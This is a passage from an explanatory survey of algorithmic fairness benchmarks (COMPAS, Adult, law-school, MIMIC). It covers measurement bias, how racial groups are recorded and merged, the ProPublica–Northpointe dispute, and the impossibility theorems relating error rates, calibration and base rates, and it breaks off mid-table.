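Some of the recorded measurements are less accurate for one group than another, which the comparisons so far do not account for. A pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger, misses dangerously low oxygen more often in Black patients than in white patients. A blood-gas test, which uses blood from an artery, is more reliable.

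The mortality benchmark has an oxygen saturation value for 43 of the 48 hours on average, but a blood pH for only six. Staff don't draw arterial blood nearly every hour, so most of the oxygen values must come from oximeters. If two patients have a true saturation of 86 percent, but the oximeter shows 87 for one and 92 for the other, a model will tend to predict a lower risk of death for the second. Removing race from the features doesn't correct this, because the error is in the oxygen values.

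The error can also affect care. A doctor who sees a reading of 92 may give less oxygen, and the database records that decision too. Meng and colleagues found that Black patients in MIMIC-IV were less likely to receive ventilation, and received it for less time. Oximeter errors, differences in illness and differences in doctors' judgment are all possible causes, and Meng and colleagues warn that their comparison can't separate them.

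*BOLD*, a dataset for studying the problem, pairs oximeter readings with blood-gas results from MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and eICU, which covers many American hospitals. It includes only patients whose doctors ordered a blood-gas test, and they may be sicker than other patients.

Unequal testing causes a related problem. If doctors order fewer tests for one group, the benchmark script will fill in more "normal" values for that group, and its sickest members will look healthier than they are. The network has columns that mark filled-in values, and the logistic regression has the number of measurements, so both can learn that a missing test often means a doctor wasn't worried. This is useful if doctors worry equally about equally ill patients, but otherwise the models learn to repeat the doctors' misjudgments. Röösli and colleagues report how often each variable is missing overall, but not for each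 group. Any audit of the benchmark could easily add the figures by group.

### Death and treatment as labels

The care patients receive affects whether they die, although death seems a more objective label than arrest. A very ill patient who survives because of aggressive treatment counts as a negative case, so a model may learn that the same symptoms are less dangerous than they would be without treatment. If two groups receive different treatment, equally ill patients from each can have different labels.

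The in-hospital death label also depends on where patients die. When a patient and their family decide to stop seeking a cure, the hospital may discharge the patient to a hospice. *In-Hospital Mortality Prediction among Intensive Care Unit Patients with Acute Ischemic Stroke* (2025) lists this as a limitation of its MIMIC-IV label, which would count such a patient as a survivor. Meng and colleagues cite earlier work that found differences in end-of-life care between Black and white patients in MIMIC-III. If one group chooses hospice more often, its recorded death rate will be understated relative to other groups, and a model that correctly rates its hospice patients as high-risk will seem to raise false alarms.

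Predicting a treatment is more obviously flawed, because a model that predicts ventilation learns who received it rather than who needed it. The model may still score well on measures that use the recorded label if it reproduces the unequal rates that Meng and colleagues found.

MIMIC-IV version 2.0, released in June 2022, partly remedies this problem for deaths. The maintainers added deaths outside the hospital from state records, which raised the number of intensive-care patients with a known date of death from 8,223 to 23,844. The records cover only the first year after a patient's last discharge, and many of those deaths may have had little to do with the intensive-care stay. But researchers can use them to count deaths within, say, 30 days of admission, wherever they happened. Meng and colleagues used a version that lacked these records.

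## How sensitive attributes are recorded, merged and dropped

All four datasets have columns for race and sex, but different people filled them in, and researchers often merge or delete groups before they measure fairness. Who recorded the attributes and how the groups were changed can each affect how unfair a model looks.

### Who recorded race and sex

| Dataset | Who supplied a person's race | How Hispanic people appear |
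|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | The sheriff's office | As one of the races |
| Adult | A member of the household, in a survey | Not at all; they are spread across the races |
| Law school | The student, on a questionnaire | As Hispanic, Mexican American or Puerto Rican |
| MIMIC | The patient or hospital staff, at admission | In a single column for race and ethnicity |

A Cuban American who considers himself white could be Hispanic in COMPAS and MIMIC but white in Adult.

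ProPublica used the race recorded by the sheriff's office, which could reflect a defendant's answer, an identity document or an officer's impression. In the survey behind Adult, one person usually answers for the whole household, so some people's race was reported by a relative. Students in the law-school dataset presumably reported their own race.

These sources can disagree about the same person, and the best one depends on the question. An officer's impression may be more useful than the person's own answer for studying whether police treat people differently because of how they look. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) criticises fairness research for treating race as a fixed attribute and ignoring such differences. *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs,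 2023) reviews 60 papers from a leading fairness conference and finds inconsistent notions of race, sometimes within a single analysis. *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness* (Mickel, 2024) adds that researchers seldom justify the racial categories they choose.

The MIMIC documentation is inconsistent about sex. For emergency visits, *The edstays table* describes race as self-reported and gender as the "administrative gender" in the hospital's system. But the *patients table* defines gender as "genotypical sex", as does *The patients table* for the older database. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) notes that the documentation doesn't describe how the genotyping was done. The column probably contains what staff entered when they registered the patient.

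### Eight ways of handling race in COMPAS

Simson and colleagues took their 280 dataset uses from 142 papers published up to mid-2021. Of these papers, 69 used COMPAS, and 59 of those gave enough information to reconstruct how they handled the race column.

The 59 papers handled race in eight different ways. Researchers deleted some racial groups in 38 of them, most often everyone who was not Black or white, and merged groups in 20, for example into "African-American" and "Other". In 53 papers, just two groups remained. Only one paper used all six original categories, and it was the only one that kept Asian or Native American defendants as separate groups. Both groups are so small that they are nearly invisible in Simson and colleagues' chart of the data.

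The team suspects that researchers do this because having only two groups makes it easier to develop new methods and to compare methods. Few papers explain the choice.

Other choices are often harder to reconstruct than the handling of race. About half of the 262 experiments that involved prediction did not clearly identify their features: 98 gave too little information, and another 34 left readers to guess. In 41 cases, the prediction target could not be determined. Source code could be found for only 108 of the 280 dataset uses.

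Clear documentation lets readers find mistakes, though it doesn't prevent them. For example, 10 of 22 papers on German Credit reported extracting the customers' sex from a column that does not contain it.

### The Bank Marketing test

Simson and colleagues used the Bank Marketing dataset to test whether such choices matter. The dataset covers a Portuguese bank's phone calls, and the model has to predict whether a customer will open a term deposit after the call. They did not run this test on COMPAS, Adult, the law-school data or MIMIC.

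Nine papers in the collection prepared the Bank Marketing dataset in seven different ways. Some used a different version of the file. Some compared customers by age and others by job or marital status, and those that used age divided it into two groups in three different ways.

The team trained 13 models on each of the seven variants and averaged the results over ten random train-test splits. It ranked the models by F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and by equalized odds difference. Its formula for equalized odds difference uses only the gap in true positive rate, which other papers call the equal opportunity difference.

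Finally, it compared the rankings between variants, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.747 for rankings by F1 score and 0.04 for rankings by equalized odds difference. In one run, the second-fairest model on one variant was the second least fair on another. Rankings by demographic parity difference were more stable, probably because that measure uses every test row, while equalized odds difference depends partly on the true positive rate, which uses only people with a positive label.

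The team repeated the test with algorithms designed to be fair, measuring accuracy and a ratio of positive predictions. The fairness rankings were again unstable.

Some of this instability is expected. A model that makes similar errors for old and young customers won't necessarily do so for married and single ones. The models also differed less in fairness than in F1 score (an average range of 0.10 compared with 0.20), so small random changes could reorder them more easily. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of merging groups, but it gives good reason to doubt any claim that a model is the fairest "on Bank Marketing" when the paper doesn't describe how the data was prepared.

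### How merging changes a gap

ProPublica's published error tables make it possible to isolate that effect for the COMPAS score. One table covers all 7,214 defendants in the two-year file, one covers Black defendants and one covers white defendants. Subtracting the Black and white counts from the totals gives the table for the other 1,064 people. Of the 680 who had no new arrest, 128 had a medium or high score, and of the 384 who were arrested again, 223 had a low score.

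The table below applies four groupings to the same people and the same scores.

| Groups compared | False positive rates | False negative rates | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white (others deleted) | 44.8%, 23.5% | 28.0%, 47.7% | 21.4 points |
| Black, everyone else | 44.8%, 22.0% | 28.0%, 50.7% | 22.8 points |
| White, everyone else | 23.5%, 37.7% | 47.7%, 33.0% | 14.7 points |
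| Black, white, others | 44.8%, 23.5%, 18.8% | 28.0%, 47.7%, 58.1% | 30.1 points |

Comparing white defendants with everyone else shrinks the gap in false positive rates by about a third, because the "others" have a low rate that offsets the high rate of Black defendants. With three groups, the measure becomes the gap between the highest and lowest rates, which is twice the white/non-white gap. Changing the grouping can therefore alter the measured disparity as much as a bias mitigation method that halves it.

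On MIMIC, merging groups can reverse a gap. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) divides the mortality benchmark's 21,139 stays into white, Black and "other", and reports who is in the "other" group.

| Group | Stays | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| White | 14,995 | 12.9% |
| Black | 2,015 | 9.2% |
| Hispanic | 679 | 8.1% |
| Asian | 492 | 13.8% |
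| Other or no matching category | 573 | 14.0% |
| Declined to answer | 199 | 12.6% |
| Unknown | 2,186 | 20.3% |

If a researcher counts everyone not recorded as white as non-white, the non-white death rate is about 13.9 percent, one point higher than the white rate. Removing patients who declined to answer or whose race is unknown lowers the non-white rate to about 10.3 percent, 2.6 points below the white rate. A model whose average predicted risk matched the death rate in each of these groups would show the same reversal.

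The figures also help explain the high death rate that Röösli and colleagues found among patients of "other" race. About three quarters of the patients outside the four named groups are of unknown race, so that result mostly reflects patients whose race is missing from the records.

Deleting these patients also has a drawback. *See Me, Believe Me* (2024), a study of MIMIC-III, removes everyone recorded as unknown, other or multiracial, along with those who declined to answer. A similar rule would remove 14 percent of the benchmark's stays and about a fifth of its deaths. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025) leaves out Native American patients because there are too few of them, and "Other" because it is too vague. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) keeps people of unknown race but puts them in a category called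 "Unknown/Other".

The catch-all "Other" category can be larger than a named group. In the MIMIC-IV data that *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) uses, "Other" has 3,761 patient encounters, compared with 2,327 for Black patients.

### What broad categories conceal

Even a clearly named group can be too broad. *Pain Reassessment from Pulse Waveforms with Language Model Explanations* (2026) reports 36 ethnicity categories in its sample of MIMIC-III patients, and most fairness studies reduce these to five or fewer.

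Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, tested what broad race categories hide. They used about 418,000 emergency visits from MIMIC-IV, where patients could choose a broad category such as "Asian" or a narrower one such as "Asian - Chinese". About one in five chose a narrower one. The team divided Asian, Black, Hispanic and white patients into 26 smaller groups, with separate groups for those who had given only a broad category.

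They trained logistic regressions to predict three outcomes: admission to hospital, death or a rapid transfer to intensive care, and a return visit within three days. They evaluated each model with four measures, including AUROC and the false positive and false negative rates. In 9 of the 12 combinations of outcome and measure, results varied more, on average, between the small groups within a broad group than between the four broad groups, and in some combinations more than twice as much. For all three outcomes, for example, the models did worse on Brazilian patients, whom they count as white, than on white patients overall.

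Figures for small groups are noisier, which could exaggerate this variation. Movva and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison after cutting the broad groups down to about the size of the small ones, and the same nine combinations still showed more variation within broad groups. For two of the three outcomes, group size also did not correlate significantly with model performance.

Different outcome rates explain part of the variation, but AUROC also varied and did not correlate with those rates. Some features seem to mean different things in different groups. Within three of the four broad groups, the urgency score that nurses give on arrival related differently to death or intensive care from one small group to another.

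All the visits were to one Boston hospital, so the results for particular groups may not hold elsewhere. They also depend on how the team assigned small groups to broad ones, and researchers disagree about that. Movva and colleagues count Portuguese patients as white, while Brown BCBI's *dataset demographics*, a Brown University summary of MIMIC-IV, has a group called "Hispanic/Latino/Portuguese".

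### Attributes that researchers rarely study

Simson and colleagues also checked 36 fairness datasets for the attributes that anti-discrimination laws and human rights agreements protect. None of the datasets recorded religion. Three recorded a disability or health condition, but no experiment used it to compare groups. Socioeconomic status was more often available, but researchers seldom used it as a sensitive attribute, partly because income or wealth is often what the model predicts, as on Adult.

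The race column can't always substitute for a missing column for another sensitive attribute. Until 2024, the US government's standard categories counted Middle Eastern and North African people as white, so researchers can't use a column based on those categories to detect discrimination against them.

The four datasets have some neglected columns. US fair-lending law protects marital status and national origin. Adult records marital status and native country, but its usual sensitive attributes are sex, race and age. MIMIC-III has a religion column that MIMIC-IV lacks, so comparing patients by religion requires the older database.

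Simson and colleagues checked papers from two 2023 conferences to see whether habits had changed. They found isolated experiments on disability, sexual orientation and property, and none on religion. Adult was still the most used dataset (13 uses), followed by folktables (10) and COMPAS (8). This check did not cover how researchers merged or deleted groups.

### The case for two groups

Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) defend the use of two groups in *Where to Intervene?*, which compares bias mitigation methods on artificial data generated to protect people's privacy. They argue that most fairness definitions and mitigation methods were developed or tested for two groups and a yes-or-no label. The software package AI Fairness 360 also supports only two groups for the methods they use, so using two groups lets them compare every method in the same way.

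That is a reasonable defence of an experiment that compares methods, as long as its conclusions are limited to two groups. It is a weaker defence of comparing results between papers, because papers that use the same software package don't necessarily use the same data. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, the December 2025 paper that treats its benchmarks as already clean enough, also uses AI Fairness 360. It lists 7,214 rows for COMPAS and 48,842 for Adult, while Angelozzi and Arcolezi have 5,050 and 47,621.

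*Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* chooses its datasets because earlier research used them widely, and it follows the set-up of recent studies to make its comparisons fair. But its version of Adult has only 7 of the original's 14 features, so someone had already made choices about the data, and using this version without more cleaning means accepting those choices.

The paper's own method goes further and edits the sensitive attribute. On Adult, the simpler version changes the recorded sex of some men in the training data with incomes above $50,000 to female, until recorded sex and income are no longer correlated. This may produce a fairer model, but the edited column no longer accurately records people's sex.

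Simson and colleagues recommend that authors state whether their methods work for more than two groups and report how uncertain the results are for small groups. Publishing the four confusion-matrix counts for every original group would also help, because readers can't recalculate a gap under other groupings from the final difference alone. ProPublica's three small tables are enough to recalculate the COMPAS gap under four groupings.

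## Unequal base rates and why fairness measures disagree

ProPublica's tables for the COMPAS score also started the best-known argument in algorithmic fairness. ProPublica and the vendor, Northpointe, used the same counts and made no counting errors, but they reached opposite conclusions about whether the score was biased.

### The 2016 dispute

The counts cover the Black and white defendants in ProPublica's two-year file. "Flagged" means a medium or high score.

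| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica based its charge that COMPAS was biased on the tool's false positive and false negative rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score.

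Northpointe responded with a 37-page report. The company's summary, equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, claims that the data show no racial bias when analyzed with the correct statistics, which for Northpointe were the predictive values. A judge who sees a flag wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and that likelihood was similar for both races. The company also accused ProPublica of ignoring base rates, and argued that an unbiased score will produce unequal error rates when the groups' scores are spread differently.

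ProPublica replied that the score may look fair to a judge but not to a defendant. COMPAS flagged more Black defendants as higher risk than police rearrested (59 percent versus 51 percent), but fewer white defendants (35 percent versus 39 percent). ProPublica also mixed up two measures when it wrote that 45 percent of higher-risk Black defendants and 23 percent of higher-risk white defendants were misclassified. Those figures are false positive rates, the shares of defendants with no new arrest who were flagged. Among flagged defendants, the share with no new arrest was lower for Black defendants (37 percent) than for white defendants (41 percent).

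A second reply, ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, denied that the reporters had ignored base rates. In their regression, Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age, sex and criminal history who had the same outcome. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because people with the same outcome can have different risks. If more Black defendants had a high risk, those who avoided arrest would still tend to have higher scores than white defendants who avoided it.

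The technical response also cites likelihood ratios (the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate) of 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. The ratio measures how much a flag multiplies the odds of a new arrest. White defendants start from lower odds (0.65 compared with 1.06), so even with the higher ratio, a flagged white defendant has a 59 percent probability of a new arrest, compared with 63 percent for a flagged Black defendant. ProPublica took the ratios to mean that flagged white defendants are more likely to reoffend, contrary to its own table.

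### Why the rates can't all be equal

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' measures are tied together by arithmetic. We can write the false positive rate (false positives ÷ negatives) as a product of three fractions, in which the true positives and the positives cancel out:

FPR = (positives ÷ negatives) × (false positives ÷ true positives) × (true positives ÷ positives)

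If p is the base rate, the first fraction is p/(1 − p), the odds of a positive label. The second compares wrong flags with right ones, so it is (1 − PPV)/PPV, where PPV is the positive predictive value. The third is the true positive rate, or 1 − FNR. This gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

ProPublica's counts give back both of its false positive rates:

- Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448
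- White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235

The first factor is 1.63 times as large for Black defendants as for white defendants. If a score had the same predictive value and the same false negative rate for both races, its false positive rate would therefore be 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. Across all defendants in the file, COMPAS has a predictive value of 61 percent and a false negative rate of 37 percent. If both races had those values, the false positive rates would be 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants. The difference in base rates alone would thus produce a gap of 16 points, compared with the actual gap of 21.

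The identity holds for any table of counts, including one with bad labels. Correcting the cutoff error that Barenstein found lowers the base rates to 43 and 30 percent but doesn't bring them closer together.

Chouldechova describes three options, each of which equalizes two of the rates and lets the third differ. The table shows what each option would require if those two rates for Black defendants had to match the current rates for white defendants.

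| Rates made equal | Rate left unequal | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and FPR | False negative rate | 68% | 47.7% |
| PPV and FNR | False positive rate | 38% | 23.5% |
| FPR and FNR | Positive predictive value | 70% | 59.1% |

The first option would mean missing about two thirds of Black recidivists, compared with 28 percent now. Chouldechova thinks the third option may be best in some cases. A court could move towards it by using a different cut-off for each race.

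She cares about error rates because they can turn into unequal penalties. Suppose a court gives every flagged defendant ten months in jail and everyone else none. Among people who would not reoffend, Black defendants would serve about two months more on average than white defendants, which is ten months times the gap in false positive rates. Among recidivists, the gap in false negative rates would also add about two months for Black defendants. This sentencing rule is hypothetical, and Broward mainly used the score before trial.

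Longer criminal records explain only part of the gap. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. When Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, the ratio fell to 1.7.

### The same conflict for risk scores

Chouldechova's identity is about yes-or-no flags. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for predicted probabilities. They considered three conditions:

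- **Calibration within groups:** in each group, predicted risks match the observed rates.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people with a negative label have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people with a positive label have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal base rates.

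The proof is short. Let x be the average score of people with a negative label and y the average for those with a positive label. If a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so (1 − p)x + py = p. Rearranging gives

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

Balance requires recidivists to have the same average score in both groups, and non-recidivists to do so as well. When base rates differ, a calibrated score can meet both requirements only if it predicts perfectly, giving every recidivist 100 percent and everyone else 0. With Broward County's base rates, if a calibrated score averaged 60 percent for recidivists of both races, it would average 42 percent for Black defendants who did not reoffend and 26 percent for white defendants who did not.

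Even coming very close to meeting all three conditions requires almost perfect prediction or almost equal base rates. The theorem also applies to judges who estimate risk without a computer. A score can still meet both balance conditions if it does not have to be calibrated.

Demographic parity also conflicts with calibration. Within each group, a calibrated score averages to that group's base rate, so groups with different base rates can't have the same average score.

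### Are error rates the right thing to compare?

The theorems don't settle which measure a court should care about. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that unequal error rates are a poor sign of discrimination, and that the theorems mostly show that flawed measures conflict with each other. It recommends estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and then applying the same cut-off to everyone.

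Corbett-Davies and Goel give an example that uses the COMPAS dataset to predict arrests for violence. The base rates are 21 percent for Black defendants and 12 percent for white defendants. Suppose society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which implies a cut-off of 25 percent risk. A larger share of Black defendants is above that cut-off, including a larger share of those who would not have reoffended, so their false positive rate is higher even though everyone faces the same standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality. Whether a decision rule is fair depends on how it treats people at the cut-off, but an error rate also includes people far from it.

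Equal false positive rates would require a cut-off of about 31 percent for Black defendants and 17 percent for white ones. (The paper prints these figures the other way round, which contradicts its explanation that white defendants would face the stricter rule.) A white defendant with a 20 percent risk would then go to jail, although society's trade-off doesn't justify jail at that risk, while a Black defendant with a 28 percent risk would go free. Since most victims of violent crime know the offender, much of the resulting harm would fall on Black communities.

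A court could also equalise the false positive rates by making worse predictions. The model in the example ranks Black defendants about as well as white ones, with AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.75, so poor information about Black defendants doesn't explain their higher false positive rate. Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred the Black defendants' scores by pooling low-risk and high-risk people and giving them all the pool's average score. By the time the false positive rates were equal, the AUROC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than guessing. At that point, the court would no longer be jailing the riskiest people.

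Long (2020) goes further in *Fairness in machine learning*, arguing that equal false positive rates tell us nothing about fairness. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) extend the criticism to other formal definitions in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, the longer journal version of the earlier paper. They find that these definitions typically lead to policies that are worse on every goal than another available policy.

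Corbett-Davies and Goel object to comparing positive predictive values, Northpointe's preferred measure, for the same reason, and they don't think calibration is enough either. A bank that scored people only on their postcode could deny loans to creditworthy Black applicants, and its scores could still be calibrated for each race. The COMPAS score isn't calibrated by sex, since women with a score of 7 reoffend about as often as men with a 5.

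*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* offers a defense of error rates and balance based on horizontal equity, the principle that people who are alike in the relevant respect should be treated the same. If the court wants to know who will reoffend, two people who won't reoffend are alike in that respect. A system that regularly gives higher scores to non-reoffenders of one race therefore treats like people differently without justification.

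The disagreement is about which defendants count as alike. A single cut-off treats people alike if they have the same estimated risk, which is all a judge can know at the time. Error rates compare people who later behaved the same way. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue convincingly against forcing error rates to be equal, but less convincingly for ignoring them. A gap in false positive rates can't prove discrimination, but it does show which group is harmed more by mistakes. Corbett-Davies and Goel also accept that detaining Black defendants might do more social harm than detaining others, which could justify different cut-offs.

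### Whether the base rates are right

Every calculation so far takes the recorded base rates as given, but they are based on arrests, which are only a proxy for offending. If the errors in that proxy differ by race, the base rates are wrong by different amounts for different groups, and so are all the measures that depend on them.

Fogliato and colleagues worked through a hypothetical case in which white defendants reoffend as often as Black defendants but are arrested less often. The true base rates are then equal, so neither theorem forces the measures to conflict, but the gaps in error rates remain. Northpointe couldn't attribute those gaps to base rates, because the score would be missing more of the white recidivists. Nobody knows whether this happened in Broward, but the base-rate defence of COMPAS depends on it not having happened.

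Corbett-Davies and Goel see no easy solution to this problem. They also point out that a real difference in base rates may result from past discrimination. That would be a reason to address the difference, but it wouldn't make the risk estimates inaccurate.

### Base rates in Adult, the law-school data and MIMIC

The identity also shows how strongly the measures must conflict on other datasets. If a model has the same predictive value and false negative rate in both groups, the ratio of the groups' false positive rates must equal the ratio of their odds of a positive label.

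| Dataset and label | Groups | Base rates | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, new arrest | Black, white | 51.4%, 39.4% | 1.6 |
| Adult, income above $50,000 | Men, women | 30%, 11% | 3.5 |
| Adult, income above $50,000 | Everyone else, Black | 25%, 12% | 2.5 |
| Law school, passes first time | White, Black | 91.9%, 61.4% | 7.1 |
| Law school, passes eventually | White, Black | 96.7%, 77.6% | 8.5 |
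| MIMIC, death in hospital | White, Black | 12.9%, 9.2% | 1.5 |
| MIMIC, death in hospital | Medicare, private insurance | 15.3%, 10.2% | 1.6 |
| MIMIC, death in hospital | Women, men | 13.5%, 13.0% | 1.0 |

The Adult rates are approximate, derived from the income percentiles that Ding and colleagues reported and the shares of women (about a third) and Black people (about a tenth) in the dataset. The law-school rates come from Wightman's full study, and the MIMIC rates from the mortality benchmark.

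The conflict between fairness measures is much stronger on the law-school data than on COMPAS, which made it famous. Suppose a school builds a system to warn students who may fail the bar exam on their first attempt. In each group, the system finds 30 percent of the students who fail, and 60 percent of its warnings are correct. It would then wrongly warn 13 percent of the Black students who go on to pass, but only 2 percent of the white ones. If the label is instead whether students ever pass, the racial gap in pass rates narrows from 30 points to 19, but the conflict gets worse because almost all white students eventually pass. The measures barely conflict when comparing men with women, who pass at nearly the same rate.

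Calibration conflicts with demographic parity on Adult because a calibrated model must give men an average predicted probability of a high income about 19 points higher than women's. Balagopalan and colleagues report a similar demographic parity difference of 17.5 points, based on yes-or-no predictions instead of average probabilities. To remove the gap in average probabilities, a model has to underestimate men's chances of a high income or overestimate women's.

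On MIMIC, unequal base rates force very little disagreement between fairness measures in practice. The benchmark model that Röösli and colleagues audited flags few patients, and about 61 percent of its flags are correct. If it had the same predictive value and identified the same share of deaths in both groups, its false positive rates would be 2.4 percent for white patients and 1.6 percent for Black patients, a gap too small to matter much. The lower AUROC they found for Black patients needs another explanation, because AUROC compares positives with negatives within each group and neither theorem requires it to differ between groups.

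### A fixed total of unfairness

The theorems prove that a conflict exists but don't measure its size for a score that violates several conditions at once. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (January 2026) does this for any score that is calibrated across the whole population, even if it is not calibrated within each group:

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × difference in group share

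Imbalance is the gap in average score between people from different groups with the same label. Miscalibration is the gap in outcomes between people from different groups with the same score. Both are weighted sums that give a gap more weight when it affects many people and both groups are well represented. The mean squared error is the Brier score. The last term is one group's share of the people with a positive label minus its share of those with a negative label. The paper calls the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

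The paper's version of the identity for yes-or-no flags applies to ProPublica's counts. Black defendants are 66.3 percent of the people with a new arrest and 54.7 percent of those without one, a difference of 0.116. Treating the flag as a two-valued score gives a mean squared error of 0.226. Multiplying the difference by this error gives 0.0263, which splits into 0.0147 for unequal error rates and 0.0116 for unequal predictive values.

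By this accounting, the unfairness ProPublica complained of makes up 56 percent of the total, and the kind Northpointe said was absent makes up the other 44 percent. Most of that 44 percent comes from defendants with low scores, among whom 35 percent of Black and 29 percent of white defendants were arrested again. The gap was smaller among defendants with higher scores, at 63 percent of Black and 59 percent of white defendants.

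The Kleinberg result follows from this identity. If imbalance and miscalibration are both zero, either prediction is perfect (the mean squared error is zero) or the groups have equal base rates. The identity also implies that a more accurate model has less total unfairness, which goes against the common idea that fairness always reduces accuracy.

The paper tested the identity on its four datasets, which include COMPAS and Adult. It trained four types of model on each dataset, gradually added features, and recalibrated the scores. The total fell as accuracy improved, closely following the predicted line. Since the identity is a mathematical fact, this result mainly confirms that real samples are large enough for it to hold approximately.

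The second experiment applied bias mitigation methods from Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 to the same datasets. Methods that reduced either imbalance or miscalibration tended to increase the other. They also tended to lower accuracy, which raised the total. The paper also reports results for logistic regressions trained with a growing penalty on imbalance among people with a positive label. On some datasets, the penalty reduced imbalance among people with a negative label as well. On COMPAS, it reversed that second imbalance to favour the opposite group. A team that reports only the measure its method targets would miss these other effects.

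The identity adds gaps with their signs, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel. A score that is too harsh on Black defendants who won't reoffend and too lenient on those who will could have a small total and still be very unfair. A smaller total also doesn't guarantee a smaller gap on any particular measure. When Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred the Black defendants' scores by pooling people and giving them their average risk, accuracy fell and the false positive rates became equal. This pooling keeps scores calibrated, so if the scores were calibrated for each race beforehand, the identity implies that the overall imbalance in average scores grew.

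The strict conflict also depends on having a yes-or-no label. The paper gives an invented example in which outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a model's only input is whether each person is in the upper or lower half. It predicts 0.75 for the upper half and 0.25 for the lower. One group makes up 90 percent of the upper half and 10 percent of the lower half, but within each half, group membership is unrelated to the outcome. The groups' average outcomes are 0.7 and 0.3, yet the predictions are calibrated within both groups and balanced at every outcome. Real data will rarely meet these conditions exactly, but a model that predicts a law student's grade average or a person's income in dollars doesn't automatically face the same impossibility as one that predicts passing the bar or earning more than $50,000.

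## Rare outcomes and small groups

A skewed base rate can distort a fairness measurement even when the rate is the same in every group. The COMPAS labels are nearly balanced, with 45 percent of defendants arrested again. In the law-school data, only about 5 percent of students never pass the bar exam, and in the MIMIC mortality benchmark about 13 percent of patients die. With labels this uneven, a model that has learned nothing can be very accurate and show no disparity by predicting the more common outcome for everyone.

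### A useless model with perfect fairness scores

Suppose a model predicts that every law student will pass. By Wightman's figures, 94.8 percent eventually did, so the model is right almost 95 percent of the time. Its demographic parity difference is zero because it predicts a pass for every student, white or Black. For the same reason, its true positive rate and false positive rate are both 100 percent in every group. The equalized odds difference is therefore also zero, even though the model identifies none of the students who need help.

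A model that always predicts the more common outcome is right 87 percent of the time on MIMIC, where it predicts that everyone survives, but only 55 percent of the time on COMPAS. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* rejects accuracy as a measure for imbalanced data because such a useless model can score well. The model does no better than chance on balanced accuracy, where it scores 50 percent, or on AUROC, where it scores 0.5.

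The law-school models of Balagopalan and colleagues came close to this before the team balanced the training data. A paper that reports a small gap on this dataset should therefore also report how many of the failures its model correctly predicted.

### How the cut-off limits the gap

If a calibrated model gives 30 percent of a group a risk of at least one half, then at least 15 percent of the group must turn out positive. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove the general rule:

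share flagged ≤ base rate ÷ cut-off

At the usual cut-off of 0.5, a calibrated model can flag at most twice the base rate. On MIMIC, the limit is 26 percent of white patients and 18 percent of Black patients, so the demographic parity difference can't exceed 26 points. In practice it will be much smaller. The benchmark model that Röösli and colleagues audited flagged about 5 percent of patients. A small difference on MIMIC, such as the 1.4 points that Balagopalan and colleagues found between the sexes, may partly reflect how few patients the model flags. The base rate on COMPAS is high enough that the limit on flagging doesn't matter.

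A lower cut-off can remove the limit on how many people a calibrated model flags. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that the cut-off should depend on how harmful each kind of error is. In their example, a model helps surgeons decide how extensively to operate on an ovarian tumour. Doctors often use a cut-off of 10 percent, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each malignant tumour treated. On MIMIC, a calibrated model with that cut-off could in principle flag everyone in one group, so the same model can have very different parity gaps at 10 and 50 percent.

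### Measures that rank the same models differently

In a hypothetical hospital, 100 of 1,000 patients die. One model flags only the few patients with the highest predicted risk of death, and another flags many more.

| | Flags nobody | Cautious model | Broad model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths flagged, of 100 | 0 | 30 | 80 |
| Survivors flagged, of 900 | 0 | 18 | 270 |
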